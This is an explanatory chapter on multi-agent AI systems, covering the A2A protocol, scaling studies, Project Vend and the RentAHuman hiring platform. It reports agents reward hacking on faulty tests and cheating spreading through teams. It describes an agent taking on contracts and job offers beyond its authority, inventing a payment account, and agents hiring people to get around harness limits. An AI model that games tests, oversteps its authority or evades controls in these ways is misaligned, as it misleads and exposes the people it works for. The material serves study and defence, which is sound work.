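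Software agents had languages for such requests long before language models existed. KQML, from the early 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, from later that decade, labelled each message with its purpose, such as asking or informing. FIPA-ACL defined these purposes partly by what the sender believed, which the receiving program could not check. A2A doesn't define what agents believe. Its requests can be written in plain English because language models can read ordinary sentences.

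Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. The first stable version came out in March 2026, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation that August. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reports production use in several industries, though the 150 organisations in the title support the standard and don't necessarily use it.

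### One task from start to finish

An agent that accepts work through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a structured file at a fixed place on its operator's website. The courier's card might look like this, with some required fields left out:

```
{"name": "Delivery problems agent",
 "supportedInterfaces": [{
   "url": "...",
   "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
   "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true},
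 "skills": [{
   "name": "Resolve a held parcel",
   "examples": ["Why is my parcel stuck?"]}]}
```

The card can list several interfaces in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. Other agents read the skills when deciding whether to send work to the card's agent. Since the courier writes the skills, Ghumare compares the examples to product copy rather than documentation.

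The shop's agent finds a suitable skill and sends a message:

```
{"message": {
  "messageId": "m-1",
  "parts": [{"text":
    "Parcel 603518274 is held at your depot.
     Find out why and deliver it by 10 December."}]}}
```

The courier's agent may answer a simple question with a single message. For a longer job it creates a task, which has an identifier and a state:

```
{"task": {
  "id": "task-88",
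  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}}}
```

A task is active while its state is "submitted" or "working". It pauses in "input required" or "authentication required", and it ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". A ninth state, "unspecified", is a placeholder. By default, the client's call doesn't return until the task pauses or ends. This works for a five-second answer, but the connection can time out during a twenty-minute job. A client can instead request an immediate reply and check the task periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address where the other agent's server can send them.

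In this example, the courier's agent discovers that the label lacks a flat number, so it pauses the task and asks:

```
{"statusUpdate": {
  "taskId": "task-88",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "message": {"parts": [{"text":
      "Which flat should we deliver to?"}]}}}}
```

The shop's agent finds "Flat 3" in the order record and sends it with the same task identifier, so the courier's agent can continue where it stopped. If the record had no flat number, the shop's agent should ask the customer, but it could make one up instead. The question has gone to an agent, so a person sees it only if the shop's harness passes it on.

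The courier's agent then finishes the task and returns an artifact, which is A2A's term for what a task produces:

```
{"task": {
  "id": "task-88",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
  "artifacts": [{
    "name": "delivery_booking",
    "parts": [{"text":
      "Flat 3 added. Delivery booked for 9 December."}]}]}}
```

A completed task accepts no further messages. If the van doesn't arrive on 9 December, the shop's agent has to start a new task.

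### What "completed" leaves open

The courier's agent set that final state itself. Zhu and Cai point out that a completed status does not prove that the delegator got the intended result. Here the agent has only booked a delivery, not delivered the parcel, and it would have reported the same status if the shop's agent had invented the flat number.

Opacity also removes a safeguard that the shop had with its own tools. The shop's harness could inspect a refund call and block it before it ran. With the courier's agent, the harness can inspect only the messages it sends and receives. If that agent cancels another parcel by mistake, those messages may not show it.

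Agent2Agent's security features verify different things. Google's 2025 documentation requires the server to authenticate every request, which establishes who sent it. The stable version added signed Agent Cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A signature can show that nobody has altered the courier's card, but Zhu and Cai note that it doesn't show that the agent is competent.

The shop therefore needs evidence from outside the exchange. It could call `track_parcel` on 9 December, but that tool reads the courier's own records, so the customer is a better source. The remote agent may also favor the courier's interests over the shop's. The shop supplied the goal, but the courier built the agent, gave it its authority, and may have instructed it to choose the cheapest remedy.

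### A team of researchers and its token bill

The shop has to involve the courier because the courier owns the depot and the vans. A company can choose whether to divide its own work among several agents, and the benefits of doing so have to outweigh the drawbacks.

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described such a team. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, usually three to five at once. Each researches a different part of the question in its own context and returns only its main findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to continue, and a separate agent adds citations at the end.

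A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed.

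The team also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries. When the lead agent's instructions were too short, subagents duplicated each other's work. On a question about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others ran the same searches about 2025 supply chains. Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's prompt about how much effort to use, such as one agent and three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding.

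Anthropic did not publish the scores behind the 90.2 per cent, and the comparison changed both the organisation of the work and the amount of computation at once. In the company's own analysis of performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation. Anthropic concludes that such teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

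Extra attempts can raise a score without any teamwork, as the majority vote over 21 attempts did in the ReAct experiments. If 21 agents with assigned roles had produced the same gain, it would have been easy to credit their co-operation. To find out whether organisation helps, researchers have to give a single agent the same budget as the team.

### Equal budgets, unequal results

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT attempted this with agents that use tools. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, task and way of organising agents, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers kept prompts and tools the same and gave each member of a team fewer steps, so that the team's total matched a single agent's.

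The researchers compared four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals, and a hybrid team has both a lead agent and messages between members. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change for two of the teams:

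| Task | One agent (%) | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing code | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The centralised team raised the score on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, without waiting for each other. The Minecraft tasks, however, had to be done in a fixed order. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary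 work.

Web research is the closest of these tasks to what Anthropic's team does. A lead agent made almost no difference on it, while a decentralised team did 9.2 per cent better than the single agent. These results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the web test asks for hard-to-find facts rather than long lists that a team can divide. But they are a reason not to expect a gain of 90 per cent at equal cost.

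Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks, adding more agents tends to make results worse. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark for code repair and command-line work. But its statistical support is limited, because with only six benchmarks, the estimated effect was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score also can't be the whole explanation, since single agents scored about the same on financial analysis and command-line tasks, yet a lead agent had opposite effects on the two.

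The paper also reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. The researchers estimated these numbers from records of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra effort that co-ordination failures caused. Independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents failed 53.4 per cent, so independent teams failed 1.18 times as many tasks, not 17 times as many.

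Larger teams also spend more of their effort on one another. Kim and colleagues fitted this curve to the number of turns T that a team of n agents needs:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The estimate for ten agents is about 157 turns, compared with an average of 7.2 for a single agent. This is an extrapolation, because the largest teams tested had nine members. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams that built applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight members, but their total token use kept rising with team size.

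The budgets were perhaps less equal than the design suggests. Centralised teams and single agents had nearly the same overall success rate, 46.3 and 46.6 per cent, but the teams had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. The design therefore seems to have matched the tokens agents used for reasoning, but not all the tokens they read and sent.

### Why a message can lose information

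In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) set the same total limit on reasoning tokens for one agent as for a whole team. The limit covered intermediate reasoning but not the prompt or the final answer.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let C be everything a single agent can see, Y the correct answer, and M the messages that one team member writes from C for another. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

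I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The proof is that an agent with C could write the message itself and then do whatever its colleague would have done with it. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than the colleague's, and can be lower if the message leaves out something important.

The test questions each needed several facts in sequence, as when someone asks for the founding date of the town where a film's director was born. Four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families answered them alone and in five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps for a series of workers. In the debating team, two agents answered and then criticised each other. The scores are average percentages of correct answers:

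| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the teams did better. At every higher limit, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best. Some of those ties may still reflect real differences. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set and a limit of 5,000 tokens, the debating team scored 47.0 per cent and the standard single agent 41.9 per cent, which counts as a tie because the confidence intervals overlap.

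The token limits were also maximums, so agents could use fewer. On the harder questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent used roughly half as many reasoning tokens as the sequential team. This makes the single agent's result more impressive in terms of efficiency, but it also means the two didn't do equal amounts of reasoning.

The inequality assumes that an agent makes perfect use of the information it is given, and real models don't. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the text's tokens with random ones. The single agent was still ahead when 30 per cent were replaced, but at 70 per cent the sequential team was clearly better. Dividing the work into steps seems to have helped the model separate useful information from noise.

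None of these agents had tools. A research team whose members each read dozens of web pages gathers more text than one model can use well, and in theory a team can do better under that condition. The large gain on financial analysis also came when the team had the same reasoning budget as a single agent, so the benefit of teams does not always come from using more tokens. The case for teams is good when the work divides into independent parts or when there is too much to read for one context. For a chain of reasoning that fits in one context, a company should first try giving its single agent a larger reasoning budget.

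### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

People often add a second agent to check the first. Suppose three agents each answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose that in a share ρ of cases all three agents respond identically, because they have the same weaknesses, and that otherwise they err independently. With p as each agent's error rate, the majority is wrong with probability:

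ρp + (1 − ρ)(3p² (1 − p) + p³)

The error rate is 6.4 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and returns to 10 per cent at ρ = 1, where the second and third agents add cost without reducing errors.

Zhu and Cai argue that copies of one model with different role names are likely to make correlated errors, because they share training data and often share prompts, tools and sources. A critic that reads the same misleading web page as the agent it checks may be misled in the same way.

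They don't measure the effect, but counts from Tran and Kiela give some indication. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent failed 786 of 1,175 questions, and a sequential team of the same model failed 838. Both failed on 714 of the questions, compared with about 561 if their failures had been independent. Some of this overlap would occur with any two models, because some questions are hard. The two systems also tended toward different wrong answers, so they shared a difficulty more than a specific mistake, but a vote between them still wouldn't have produced the right answer on the questions both failed.

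Using different models has not reliably solved this problem. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in 13 teams for web research, decentralised teams gained about two percentage points, mostly because of their stronger members. Centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. A checker with different evidence, such as a test suite or the customer's report that the parcel arrived, may be more useful than another agent's opinion.

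### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents that share a model may make the same mistake without any contact. They can also pick up behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

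Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or dishonestly by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

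In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted, even if it cheated. These are the main results for the model that Vaid used most, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7 |
| A sentence stating that code that passes is accepted | 44 |
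| Teammates' work, all of it honest | 4 |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94 |
| An accepted cheat, with the acceptance reversed after an audit | 68 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The figures of 94 and 4 per cent come from live teams, where the groups may also have differed in other ways, for example because some problems are easier to cheat on. Vaid got better evidence of cause by planting records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. A single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 per cent with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent with gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent with gpt-5.6-terra.

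Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the cheat remained in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too. Vaid considers two explanations. One is that the word "accepted" may work as permission, which fits the finding that agents copied the same code far more often when it had that label. The other is that the code shows agents how to pass a test that honest work cannot pass, and they can still see the code after it is rejected.

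To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the second problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions. The evidence that cheating spreads through networks therefore comes from a single programming problem, and Vaid's results do not explain why agents did not cheat on the other.

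Behaviour also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. In an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. About 80 per cent of Vaid's agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

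Even with those limits, the experiments show that testing an agent alone can underestimate how often it will cheat when it works with others. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would expect it to cheat about once in 14 attempts. For 16 such agents working separately, that means about one cheat on average, and a 69 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.69). But if the agents share a record and an automatic check accepts that one cheat, nearly all of those that read it may cheat in the next round, even though the model's weights and the written rule are the same. SWE-agent showed that the software around a model affects how well it works, and these experiments show that the work of other agents also affects whether it obeys a rule.

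The habit of cheating carried over more within a conversation than between agents. Of the agents that had first seen a record with an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated.

Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating by warning the team early. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also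 help, but Vaid did not test that.

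## Project Vend and RentAHuman: agents that trade with people and hire them

An agent that trades with people has to deal with customers who bargain, joke and sometimes lie. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office to see how well it would cope. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets an agent post a task and pay a person to do it. In both cases the agent makes commitments on someone else's behalf, so it matters what that person has authorized.

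### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop during a first phase that lasted about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. Its prompt included an instruction to make a profit, a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and a starting balance, though the published version omits the amount.

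Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging platform. It kept notes on balances and plans because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. It also had an email tool for ordering stock and requesting physical work, but the tool could not send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Its staff also restocked the shop, and the prompt set an hourly fee for their labour.

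The agent, Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But the shop lost money, most steeply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius bought a lot of them and priced them below cost. It also gave discount codes to people who argued for them, gave some goods away, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

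Claudius also made strange errors that had little to do with trade. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

### Missing tools and poor judgement

By that December, when Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend* (2025), the business had grown to San Francisco, New York and London and rarely had a week with a loss. The agent had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. It had new instructions and more tools, and it worked with two other agents, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash and a designer of custom merchandise named Clothius.

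Some of the new tools supplied information that Claudius had lacked. The inventory system now always displayed what the shop had paid for each item, which made it easier to avoid selling at a loss. Customer-management software tracked orders and deliveries, and a web browser let Claudius check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites. Another tool allowed it to create payment links and collect the money before ordering anything.

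Claudius made other early errors even though it had the information it needed. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sells online in the United States for $15. Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after another customer pointed out that the same drink was free in a staff fridge next to the shop. When an employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Poor memory may have contributed to the return of the discount codes, but not to the other two decisions. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

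A tool also helps only if the agent uses it. Claudius priced the metal cubes without doing any research, even though it could already search the web. One of the most effective changes in the second phase was a procedure that required the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic.

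The CEO agent was less useful. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic notes that the CEO agent ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Clothius did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job.

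Because Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and number of agents over the same period, the results can't show how much each change contributed. The customers' behavior also changed, since employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. A person was still involved in every purchase because Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment interface.

### Promises nobody had authorized

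Most of the remaining errors in the second phase concerned what the agent was allowed to do. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the CEO agent were both ready to go ahead, with draft terms of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to employ anyone.

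Claudius could also be misled about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted the same way. Claudius then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to step in. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. During that test, the CEO agent was shown a forged record of a board vote and believed that its approval powers were suspended, and everything in the shop became free.

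A harness could have blocked an excessive discount at the checkout. A job offer is much harder to block, because the agent can make one just by sending a message, and that message may still bind the business. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for an agent's acts if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission to perform them. It is uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents, but Air Canada had to pay for a promise its chatbot made.

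### Hiring a person through a tool call

At the office shop, Andon Labs had agreed in advance to do the physical work. RentAHuman lets an agent recruit strangers. Zhu and Cai describe its documented steps, which an agent can carry out through an MCP server or an ordinary programming interface. If the email agent needed someone to collect a parcel from the courier's depot, its calls might look like this, with invented names:

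```
search_people(near="courier depot", skill="driving")
create_bounty(pay=25, task="Collect parcel 603518274,
    take it to Flat 3 and photograph it at the door.")
accept_applicant(bounty="b-19", person="p-204")
get_evidence(bounty="b-19")
release_payment(bounty="b-19")
```

The site calls a paid task a "bounty." The platform holds the money in escrow until the requester releases it. A person drives to the depot between the third and fourth calls. The agent then has to judge from a photograph whether the right parcel reached the right door.

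More than 776,000 people had signed up to do such work by July 2026, according to a platform figure reported in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Far fewer seem to have been paid. A reporter who spent two days looking for work there in the platform's first weeks earned nothing, judging by the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

### What 303 postings asked for

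*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the site's early weeks. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible postings. These offered 12,049 places, since one posting can hire hundreds of people. The median price was $25 per worker.

RentAHuman gives each poster an identifier that depends on how they connected. By this measure, 204 postings came through the website, 52 through the programming interface and 47 through MCP. The last two, the "programmatic" channels, account for 99 postings, or 32.7 per cent of the total.

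A programmatic posting may come from a script that a person wrote rather than from an autonomous agent, so Mehta and Deshkumar looked for signs of automation. The median gap between consecutive programmatic postings was 240 seconds, compared with 2,021 seconds for postings made on the website, and the busiest MCP account typically posted every 28 seconds. Some postings gave `127.0.0.1` as the address for submitting results. Every computer uses that address to reach itself, so a worker who followed the instructions would have sent the result to their own machine. This suggests that software wrote these postings and nobody checked them. But these signs don't show whether an agent decided to hire someone or a script ran as its owner had programmed it.

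To identify abuse, the two researchers independently read every posting and marked whether it was relevant to security. They discussed the 24 they disagreed about and treated a posting as harmless if they still could not agree. They then sorted the relevant postings into six categories. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86 on relevance and 0.81 on category, where 1 is perfect agreement.

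| Category | Postings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Create email accounts in bulk for $12 to $15 each |
| Impersonation | 4 | Attend job interviews as someone else for $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | Phone a public library and report the answer |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1, with 500 places |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes |
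| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

Some categories involve abuse more clearly than others. Reconnaissance is the largest, but seven of its 12 postings were for phone calls to a public library, and a sample posting asked only for opening hours. Another asked someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Such tasks could help someone track a person or a building, but they could equally be tests or jokes. The impersonation job was much more clearly fraudulent, and it came through the website, as did an offer to pay for new email accounts. The study is therefore stronger evidence of fraud by people on the marketplace than of fraud by agents.

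The total number of abusive postings is also uncertain. The six categories add up to 35 postings, about 12 per cent of the sample, but the paper counts 51, or 17 per cent, in its test of automatic screening. Neither figure is unusually high for online work. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, a conventional marketplace.

In the screening test, seven simple rules flagged 52 postings, and only one of those was harmless. The rules may work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same postings, and a poster who knew the rules could reword a request to avoid them.

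These findings come from one new website at one moment, and more than half the postings date from its launch week. They also describe offers, not completed work. Workers had filled under 3 per cent of the places, and 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Requesters may be getting work for free in this way, although a single trial can't show how often.

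*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a later snapshot of 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and found 779 that advertised real tasks. Almost half required action in the physical world, 37.1 per cent asked for a photograph as proof, and 30.9 per cent asked workers to prove their identity. An agent that can't see the work needs evidence of it, and workers may have to give up some privacy to provide that evidence.

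Only 72 of the 779 listings were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and these came from 20 display names. The labels are unreliable, so this doesn't show that agents had become rarer since February. In the earlier sample, the platform recorded the poster as "human" in 300 of 303 cases, including every posting made through MCP. Three quarters of the agent-labelled listings involved physical action, compared with 44.7 per cent of those labelled human. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis to test, because many of the agent-labelled listings were for the same kind of work, research fieldwork.

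### How hired people extend an agent's reach

With a tool for hiring people, an agent can get anything done that someone is willing to do for the price. Toner and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, and the marketplace lets agents do it with a tool call. Zhu and Cai note that an agent can now buy physical presence, social influence, or access that depends on a person's identity, none of which its own software could provide.

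Limits in an agent's harness may not apply to the people it hires. Suppose the shop manager blocks the email agent from creating accounts on other websites. The agent could still pay a person to create one, and the visit would look like any other person's. Mehta and Deshkumar compare RentAHuman to services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. But people on RentAHuman can be hired for almost any errand, not just one small act of perception.

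Splitting a job among several workers can also hide its purpose. In a scenario that the researchers describe but did not observe, one worker creates verified accounts and another uses them to pose as someone in a professional setting. Neither needs to know about the other, and a worker who might refuse to take part in a fraud may not recognise it from a single task.

The principal may also not know that an agent is hiring people. An MCP account with the display name "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor. If a coding agent posted them on its own, the developer who asked it for help may not have known. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was behind the account.

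### From "handle my travel" to an enforceable permission

Hiring someone may be a sensible way to get a parcel delivered, but the instruction "deal with this customer" does not establish that the agent may hire anyone. Zhu and Cai give the example of "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and does not specify which airports are acceptable, whether a non-refundable ticket is allowed, or who may see the traveller's identity documents.

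The user could add a limit in plain language. In Project Deal, another Anthropic experiment, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that its human had allowed it to buy one thing under $5. The offer was within that limit, but a limit that exists only in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Claudius's discounts show how easily a customer can talk a model out of a rule.

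South and colleagues propose putting the limits where other software can enforce them. Their framework extends OAuth, the standard recommended in MCP for account access, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about who is logging in. It uses three digital documents, called tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. In the third, the delegation token, the user authorizes that agent to act. This token includes references to the other two, a description of what the agent may do, and an expiry time or a way for a service to check whether the user has withdrawn permission. The user signs it digitally, so a service can detect a forgery.

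Writing precise rules is tedious, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's instruction into structured rules, which the user then reviews and corrects. For "Handle my travel", the model would have to ask for the missing details, since nothing in the sentence implies a budget. If the shop manager needs to attend a trade fair in Lisbon, the result might be:

```
{"agent": "travel-agent-12",
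 "resource": "company card, at two named booking sites",
 "action": "buy one refundable return ticket to Lisbon",
 "max_price": "GBP 300",
 "expires": "2026-12-11T18:00Z",
 "approval": "ask the manager above GBP 200"}
```

The agent can buy a refundable ticket for £180 from either of the two sites without the manager's approval. At £240, the purchase waits for approval, and at £320 it fails. A £180 ticket from a third site also fails, as does any purchase after the deadline. The software that checks these rules doesn't need the agent's reasons for choosing a flight, and a persuasive message to the model doesn't change the limit.

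South and colleagues recommend concentrating on resources, such as accounts, files and payment cards, because software can list them and control who has access. Tasks are harder to define. "Buy one ticket" is clear, but a rule against "unnecessary" travel would depend on someone's interpretation.

The paper presents a design without an experiment, and leaves the accuracy of the translation step to later work. A model could turn "about £300" into £3,000, and a hurried user might approve it. Frequent requests for approval make this more likely, because people start to accept them without reading. The outside service also has to enforce the rules, because the £300 limit has no effect if a booking site ignores the token.

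### A standard for agent payments

Payment companies are developing standards so that merchants can recognise such permissions. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025 and has since given to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that works on authentication standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard to develop specifications for purchases that agents make.

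AP2 records permission in signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the money. When the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it directly. Version 0.2 added a mode for purchases while the user is away. Google's example is buying scarce tickets the moment they go on sale.

In that mode, the user signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain conditions instead of a finished order. According to a guide to the specification published by the company Eco, they can include allowed merchants and items, a budget, allowed payees and payment methods, a range of amounts and dates, and rules for repeat purchases. They must also contain the agent's public key, a code that lets others check the agent's signature. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it fills in "closed" mandates for that exact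 order and signs them with its matching private key. The payment processor accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The Lisbon permission maps onto both designs:

| Limit | Lisbon trip | South and colleagues | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Company card, two booking sites | Structured rules for accounts and services | Allowed merchants, items, payees and payment methods |
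| Amount | £300 | Spending limit enforced by the booking service | Budget and range of amounts |
| Expiry | 11 December | Expiry date or withdrawal by the user | Short expiry and range of purchase dates |
| Approval | Manager, above £200 | Request to the user for sensitive actions | User approves the final order, or the conditions in advance |

The manager could reproduce the £200 threshold with AP2 by signing an open mandate for tickets up to £200 and approving anything more expensive in person.

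A spending limit can still fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose the travel agent sends two orders at the same moment, each for a £180 ticket. Both pass because the agent has bought nothing yet when each is checked, and the manager gets two tickets for £360. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that sets the money aside before it issues a single-use permission to pay, so too little would remain for the second order. The paper also cites an AP2 extension that makes each authorization usable only once. Version 0.2 is a pre-release, and The Paypers, a trade publication, says open standards for agent purchases are still at an early stage.

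Even a working mandate controls only part of what an agent does with money. A mandate could have kept Claudius within a budget for metal cubes, but it could not have stopped Claudius from selling them at a loss. It could also limit the payment for an errand to $25 and name RentAHuman as the payee, but that payment could be for collecting a parcel or for following someone home. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore recommend that the marketplace screen the text of each task, and that a person approve postings made risky by their price, category or number of places. They also recommend that the software connecting agents to the marketplace block high-risk categories unless a person has approved them.

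## Coscientist and the Model Hardware Standard: agents that operate laboratory instruments

In an automated laboratory, an agent's commands go straight to machines rather than to a person who does the physical work. Pipetting robots, microscopes and plate readers already take instructions from computers, so a harness can connect a language model to them much as it connects one to a database. Researchers call a laboratory "self-driving" when software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and robots carry it out. Statistical algorithms made those choices before language models did, and many laboratories still use them.

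### Coscientist: four commands and a pipetting robot

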